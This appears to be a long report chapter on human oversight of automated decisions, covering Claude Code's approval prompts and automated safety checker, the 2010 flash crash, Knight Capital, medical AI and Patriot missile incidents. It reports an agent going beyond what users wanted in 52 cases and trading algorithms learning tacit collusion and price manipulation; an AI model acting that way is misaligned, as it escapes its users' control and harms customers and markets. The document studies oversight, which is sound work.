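Some of the best data from real work come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Until August 2026, it asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%. Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't checking them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude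 presented for approval, which suggests that they do consider decisions that seem worth their attention.

To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

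The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, a weakness shared by many studies of automation bias. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the result to justify asking for fewer approvals. But ordinary users also avoid approval requests. About 62% of them had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

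Reliance on the agent also grows with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something needs correcting, which is often called oversight by exception.

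The news site The Decoder was more sceptical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, because experienced users still leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The reasons for interrupting also make the figure hard to interpret. Of the interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, but 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more interruptions anyway.

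So people who approve fewer actions are not necessarily overseeing less, especially if they were approving most requests without reading them. The figures show that oversight has changed form, but they don't show whether interruptions catch as many errors as careful approval would. Relying on interruptions works only if the user notices problems in time and can undo the damage. This is easier in software because people can test a program before they release it. Anthropic says the shift from approvals to interruptions may be slower or different in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

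Even in software, people may oversee AI agents less on harder tasks. When customers built agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

### What makes a check stronger

Training helps with some errors. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Students who had learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Students did not make significantly fewer of these errors when they were told that they must verify every instruction, worked in pairs, or saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction. None of the measures helped students notice more of the events that the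 aid missed.

To keep operators from losing their skills, Bainbridge suggested that they control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or train on simulators if manual control is impractical. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most practice, because they rarely have to intervene.

Another method is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which reduces over-reliance according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. But deciding first takes time. The benefits official would have to work through every case herself, which removes most of the reason for using AI. Bainbridge describes a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

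Sampling takes less work. The official's random checks stop few individual errors, but over 250 working days she would review 24,000 decisions and find about 22 errors at the lower error rate. If the error rate doubled, she would find about 43, enough to show that something was wrong, though only after months. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors also sample people's understanding, by picking a piece of work at an AI laboratory and asking those responsible to explain it without AI assistance.

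Using AI to check AI produces the largest measured gain. In Anthropic's study, an automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker let through, so adding human review would have raised the total to just under 90%.

An earlier version of the checker did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the checker is better for people who would otherwise skip approvals, but arguably worse for those who review every action carefully. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

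An automated checker could help the benefits official catch far more errors. If it went through all 10,000 decisions and sent her the 96 most suspicious, including 8 of the 10 errors, she would catch about 7 errors a day instead of 0.09. But she would never see the other two, and if the checker got worse, fewer errors would reach her, which could make it look as if there were fewer errors to find. She would need to keep some of her 96 daily checks for decisions picked at random to find out what the checker misses.

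## Automated decisions in finance

Finance automated its decisions earlier than most industries. On a modern stock or futures exchange, programs can send thousands of orders in the time a person needs to read one, whereas a benefits official with five minutes for each case can at least read some of the decisions she answers for. In 2010 and again in 2012, trading programs did serious damage before anyone understood what was happening.

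### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The staffs of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), took nearly five months to publish their full findings. According to their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the crash began with one large order.

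At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with the market already falling, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts were tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program's only target was to keep its sales at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, in which people did part of the trading, had taken the company more than five hours.

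The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. At about 2:41 these programs started selling as well. Other buyers were scarce, so the programs traded largely with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

All this trading raised the volume, which set the pace of the original sale. For example, if 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program that targets 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 4,500 in the next. If other programs pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 150,000, the program sells 13,500, even though no new buyers have arrived.

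The fall ended at 2:45:28. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME, which runs the futures exchange, said the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The drop triggered a safeguard in the exchange's software, which paused trading for five seconds so that buyers could return. Trading resumed at 1,056.75 points, and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes.

The disruption was worse for individual shares. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading because prices were moving so sharply, which left so few offers to buy or sell that some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% above or below the shares' 2:40 prices.

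In a survey the following month, more than 80% of American retail financial advisers blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" for the volatility. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, however, found that high-frequency traders traded much as they had on the previous three days and did not cause the crash. It attributes the crash to a brief shortage of longer-term buyers. Neither explanation requires a malfunction. The programs did what their owners had set them to do, and the trouble came from how they reacted to one another.

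### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, had an ordinary software fault. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case, traces the fault to Power Peg, a function in the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether the function still worked.

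In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody did.

Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server applied the old code to 212 customer orders. The counter no longer worked, so the server kept sending orders after the customers had their shares, and it made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

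Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not stop an order. The program kept trading while the technology team looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

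When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

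Knight's staff had the authority to disconnect the program, but they lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong, the time to find out, and guidance on when to stop looking and disconnect it. The episode was only a deviation on the severity scale of Stix and colleagues, because the damage was well below $1.4 billion and people regained control the same morning.

### Limits that work at machine speed

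At 2:45:28 on 6 May 2010, software automatically stopped the futures market. It was applying a rule that people had set beforehand about what kind of price movement should stop trading. Much of the human control over trading now consists of setting limits in advance, letting computers enforce them, and using the pause to work out what to do next.

Trading halts are the best-known limit. Within weeks of the flash crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a pause in trading for any share whose price moved too far. CME has several limits on S&P 500 futures. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, outside American trading hours, trading stops for two minutes if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour, and the price cannot move more than 7% in either direction.

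Pre-trade limits apply to each order before it reaches the exchange. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. The rule was in force when Knight failed. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to the program that sent the orders. Its compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if that program malfunctioned.

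Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems traded on leftover test data and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight had made changes to prevent that exact problem from recurring but had not considered whether its other systems could send bad orders.

Since 2018, European Union rules on algorithmic trading have also required investment firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

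These controls can act in milliseconds because they do not depend on anyone understanding the fault, which may take months to explain. But an off switch cannot reverse trades that have already gone through. If Knight had disconnected after half an hour, it would still have owned many unwanted shares. Switching off can also hurt everyone else. During the flash crash, the firms that paused their systems to protect themselves together left the market with almost no buyers. Halts respond to sudden price movements, so they would miss a program that overcharged every customer slightly for years.

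Circuit breakers and kill switches work best where all trading passes through a few exchanges. At the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, the economist Adrian (2026) warned that AI may bring fast automated trading to private and over-the-counter markets, where buyers and sellers deal with each other directly. These safeguards may be less effective there.

### What AI adds

Knight could eventually trace its loss to a misplaced counter. A program that learned to trade from data may have no faulty line of code to find, which makes it harder to explain a loss and to confirm that a repair has worked. Regulators are at least as concerned about how several such programs would behave together.

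One worry is that automated trading programs will act alike. Suppose ten firms each use a program that misreads one headline in a hundred and sells when it should not. If the programs err independently, all ten will almost never misread the same headline. If all ten use the same model in the same way, they will all misread the same one headline in a hundred and sell together. Real firms would fall somewhere in between, because they give their models different data and instructions.

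In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents responding to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to learn which design features cause agents to herd in this way. The danger is plausible but unmeasured, since Breeden reported no results from the simulations.

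Researchers have more evidence about algorithms that keep prices up without any agreement. In a hypothetical example, two firms buy and sell the same share and earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. Customers trade 2 million shares a day.

- If both firms charge a spread of 4 cents, they split the business and earn $40,000 each per day.
- If one cuts its spread to 3 cents, it takes all the business and earns $60,000 that day.
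- If the other responds by cutting to 1 cent and the first has to match it, each earns $10,000 a day until the price war ends.

The firm that cuts first gains $20,000 on the first day and loses $30,000 on the second, so after two days it is $10,000 worse off. Two rival programs that learn by trial and error, and count future profits as well as today's, can both learn to stay at 4 cents. Customers then pay as much as they would under a price-fixing deal, though the firms never made one and no programmer intended the result.

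In simulations published in 2020 by the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them, without communicating. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* that simulated AI traders in a Wharton School study also drifted into manipulating prices by responding to one another's trades. Such simulations usually let a few algorithms practise against each other for a very long time in a market that hardly changes. Real markets have more participants and less stable conditions, which should make this behaviour harder to learn. If it did appear, though, regulators would struggle to prove wrongdoing because they would find no agreement.

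Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that autonomous trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) adds that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

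### How much firms have handed over

Financial firms have adopted AI widely but given it little freedom to trade. The best figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey of British firms with the Financial Conduct Authority. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 86%, compared with 75% in the 2024 edition of the Bank's report.

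According to 凤凰网, 80% of the firms in the new survey had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they were describing their own conduct to their regulators, so the 2% could be too low.

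The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that four of the five most common uses of AI were back-office functions. Traders interviewed for St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. Breeden said shoppers have mostly used agents for recommendations and completed the purchase themselves, though technology and payment companies are working to automate that step.

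Regulators do not expect this restraint to last. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* says the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced AI. Breeden called it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person involved in every action an agent takes, and raised the idea of a market-wide kill switch that could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

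International bodies are still mostly gathering information and writing guidance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, found in October 2025 that many authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI risks, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025). In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 "sound practices" for firms adopting AI, summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026).

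### Managed in trading, less so elsewhere

On balance, people have kept control of automated trading on exchanges. They gave up approving individual orders long ago, but they can still halt the market, cancel trades, punish firms and change the rules. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control fast systems without checking every action. However, gaps in those controls were exposed only by two expensive failures, and exchanges are unusually easy to control. An exchange can refuse any order, many problems show up in prices within seconds, and a firm that makes a mistake often bears much of the loss itself, as Knight did.

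Lending has few of these advantages. If a bank's AI system wrongly refuses one loan applicant in fifty, no price moves and nothing triggers a halt. The applicants bear most of the harm, and many will never find out that the bank made a mistake. Regulators can require audits and appeals, but both work slowly and depend on someone looking for the error.

Firms' limited knowledge of the AI they buy is the clearest sign of erosion. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that British firms consider most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms surveyed said they understood such systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. Three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported.

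A bank in this position may have a person approve every trade and still be unable to tell whether the risk estimates behind those trades are right. If a supplier's faulty update distorted the estimates at many banks at once, a trading halt would give the banks time, but they would need the supplier to find the fault. An exchange can pause trading for a few minutes, but regulators could not switch off a cloud company for that long without interrupting the banks that rely on it.

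## Automated decisions in medicine

Doctors usually have more time than traders to check a computer's advice, and they have years of training in the decision. Medicine is therefore a good place to test two claims behind the idea of gradual erosion: that experts defer to a machine when it is wrong, and that they lose skills when they rely on it. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

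### Deference to wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting the ratings, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

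| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures are of little use for estimating how often doctors go wrong in practice, because a hospital would hardly tolerate a product that was wrong 30% of the time and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. But they show that even very experienced readers can abandon a judgement that would probably have been right.

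Doctors can also overlook what the AI misses. In an eye-tracking experiment published in *Radiology* in July 2026, radiologists typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% of those the AI had missed, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also spent less time looking at the images the AI had wrongly cleared.

Experience sometimes fully protects readers of medical scans against an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. When the AI raised false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. This is weak evidence because each group contributed only 30 readings per condition. If the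 result holds up, losing experienced readers would also mean losing the people best able to resist a faulty system.

Newer trials have used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors who received error-free advice. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether the first group would have done better without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make that comparison and found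 that wrong advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level.

One obvious remedy is to have the AI cite its sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 doctors in dermatology. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer and citations and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's response and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

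In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's answer in its citations, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one citation supported it. The numbers are small, and doctors who were already half persuaded may have been more likely to see support in a citation. Still, the citations were meant to make checking easier, and they seem to have made some wrong answers more convincing.

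There is less evidence from real care, and it is less alarming. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of those who did not. So the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot, though this result doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

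Warnings about a chatbot's reliability can improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors used a chatbot whose advice contained errors in three of six cases. Some doctors were also shown the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light indicating how far to trust its advice in each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. But three other language models generated the traffic light, so these doctors still relied partly on AI to judge when to distrust the chatbot.

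*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials in which doctors working with a language model did not necessarily do better than the model alone. This may affect who ends up making the decisions. If the result carried over from test cases to real patients, a hospital could reasonably question whether the doctors' review was worth paying for.

### Whether doctors lose skills

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date.

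One study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. A centre that compared only its days with and without AI would have concluded that the system raised detection by almost three percentage points, although both rates were below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have exaggerated AI's benefits in this way. Their own data are inconclusive, because the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after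 adjustment for differences between patients.

The study was observational, and there are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the drop:

- The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists.
- The patients differed in age, sex and use of sedation. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks others probably remained.
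- Nobody had recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find.
- The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had practised for an average of nearly 28 years. A lapse of attention seems more likely, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that the doctors became less focused when the AI was off. In a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may shift their effort to other parts of the examination. In their view, this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In reply, the Polish team called its work "hypothesis-generating".

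A Norwegian trial has since tested the hypothesis and found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterward. For less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

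Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the Polish effect may be real but temporary. The Norwegian study could have missed a loss of skill, because some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase and had gained more than a year of practice in the meantime.

AI can also build skills. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees who practised stitching while AI showed them an expert's movements still outperformed other trainees after the guidance was turned off. Unlike the colonoscopy system, which did part of its users' work for them, this system taught trainees to do the task themselves.

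The evidence for deskilling in medicine comes mainly from one observational study, and the most direct follow-up did not confirm its finding. Neither colonoscopy study included doctors who had trained with AI from the start. Bainbridge's argument about operators who never acquire the manual skill applies most clearly to such doctors.

### Better screening with less human reading

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to one in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. Low-risk images went to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

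Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for those working without it, according to Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the higher detection rate did not bring more false alarms. In an earlier analysis, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), Hernström and colleagues counted 338 cancers found with AI and 262 without it. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the other group's 109,692.

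How much the women benefited is less certain. Some of the extra cancers had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have caused harm. Doctors diagnosed 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Still, the trial showed that the AI group did no worse on this measure, within the margin set in advance. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so the results may not hold for beginners.

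Even so, this is strong evidence that handing over part of a medical decision can be medically justified. A German study of 463,094 women, cited in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, also supports this, finding 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. A health service that refused such a system to preserve human control would probably miss cancers. This is why delegation spreads, and why warnings about automation bias alone are unlikely to stop it.

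Radiologists in the Swedish programme kept more control than the workload figures might suggest, because at least one of them still read every mammogram. The AI took over the decision about who needed a second reader, and it assigned a single reader to about 90% of the women.

### Decisions without a doctor in each case

A pilot program in Utah is meant to remove the doctor from routine prescription renewals. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the health technology company Doctronic has had permission since January 2026 to use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor. It cannot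 prescribe a new drug or change a treatment.

Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription in Utah without a doctor's approval if every safety check passes, according to the company's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*. During the first phase, however, doctors review its decisions for 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, which fall within this phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6 of every 100 cases, and without review those prescriptions would have been renewed.

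The AI may have been right even when reviewers disagreed with it, since doctors also disagree with one another. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and automation bias could have made them too willing to agree with the AI. The state has started an independent review. Doctronic had earlier told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. That was a different task, and a system should be tested on the job it will actually do.

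Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor, and the state's permission is temporary, but patients have less protection. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, summarises the concerns of the legal scholar Michelle Mello. She notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm, and worries that patients who skip the visit to a doctor will miss preventive care. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz already hopes to hand more routine work to the AI, such as ordering tests and analysing the results, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

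When insurers decide which treatments to pay for, a doctor may be involved in name only. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna said that the software was a simple sorting tool and did not use AI. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any refusal on medical grounds, so AI may not do so alone. Such a law gives clinicians authority over the decision, but they cannot exercise it properly if they spend only 1.2 seconds on each claim. Patients can appeal only if they are well enough and know how.

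### How erosion would show

Detection rates measured with AI are a poor guide to how well a hospital's doctors could perform without it. Van de Sande and colleagues propose tracking performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. Doctors tend to use more help on harder cases, which can make the comparison unfair. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* therefore recommends testing each clinician on comparable cases without AI and considering their earlier unaided results. Several years of such data, including from doctors who trained with AI, would be far more informative than three months of data from four Polish centres.

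It is easy to count how often doctors overrule an AI, but the count alone doesn't show whether they are catching its errors. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a month and 50 are wrong. A doctor who overrules 50 may have caught every error, or may have rejected 50 good recommendations and caught none. Similarly, if agreement between the doctors and the AI in the Utah pilot rose from 91% to 99%, the system might have improved or the doctors might have stopped checking its recommendations. Mixing in test cases with known errors would show which had happened, but the tests would have to be designed so that no real patient received the wrong treatment.

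An outage would test staffing as well as skill. In the Swedish trial, screening took about 1.15 readings per woman with AI and 2.07 without. If a screening programme cut its staff to match and the AI then failed, the remaining radiologists would have to do about 80% more readings than usual to return to double reading. Screening can wait a few days, but scans for suspected strokes must be read immediately. A hospital could test how well it would cope by switching the AI off for a planned day, with extra staff on call, and counting the cases its usual team completes and the mistakes it makes.

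## Automated decisions in the military

Armed forces, like hospitals, can practise working without AI, but in war the enemy determines how much time they have to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this time pressure to make military dependence on AI permanent, because "a modern force lacking such technology would be outmatched". Some weapons have been able to fire without a person's approval since the 1980s, so there is some experience to test this prediction against.

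### Where a person can stand in a strike

A strike begins when a sensor detects something. The next steps are to identify it, decide whether the rules allow an attack, fire, and guide the weapon to its target. A person or software can do any of these steps. Human control depends in large part on what happens if the person in charge does nothing.

| Role of the person | If the person does nothing | Example |
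|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack ("in the loop") | The weapon does not fire | The Patriot air defence system in semi-automatic mode |
| Can veto an attack ("on the loop") | The weapon fires | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Absent | The attack goes ahead and nobody can stop it | A drone that loses its radio link and finishes the attack |

Speed moves people from the first role to the second. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that shooting down a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to control each step. Jamming can remove people from the decision entirely, because a distant operator needs a radio link to approve or veto an attack. If the enemy cuts the link, the weapon must either abandon the attack or continue without human control.

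One switch on the Patriot missile system changes the crew's role from approving launches to vetoing them. A distracted crew could then shoot down a friendly aircraft, whereas before the change it would have failed to shoot at an enemy.

### Patriot in 2003

Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. Patriot's automatic mode came from an earlier system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley says the Army then cut crews' training and trusted the system too much.

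On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had failed, probably for lack of power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air. They had learned to react quickly and trust the Patriot system. They fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

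Commanders then put Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference made a false ballistic missile track appear on the radar. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Unlike the people who shot down the Tornado, the officer did not realise that the order would cause a launch. The interceptor found no missile, homed in on a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

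The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so there was only about one mistaken shootdown for every 20,500 sorties. But because there were so few enemy missiles, 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

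The board called for more operator control. The Air Force had already gone further by taking away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and it still controlled every launch when Hawley wrote in 2017. Training had improved by then, but Hawley thought it was still too short, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

### Target lists in Gaza

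Israel's military struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza in the first ten weeks of the war that began in October 2023, or more than 300 a day. The military said an AI system called the Gospel helped select many of them, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

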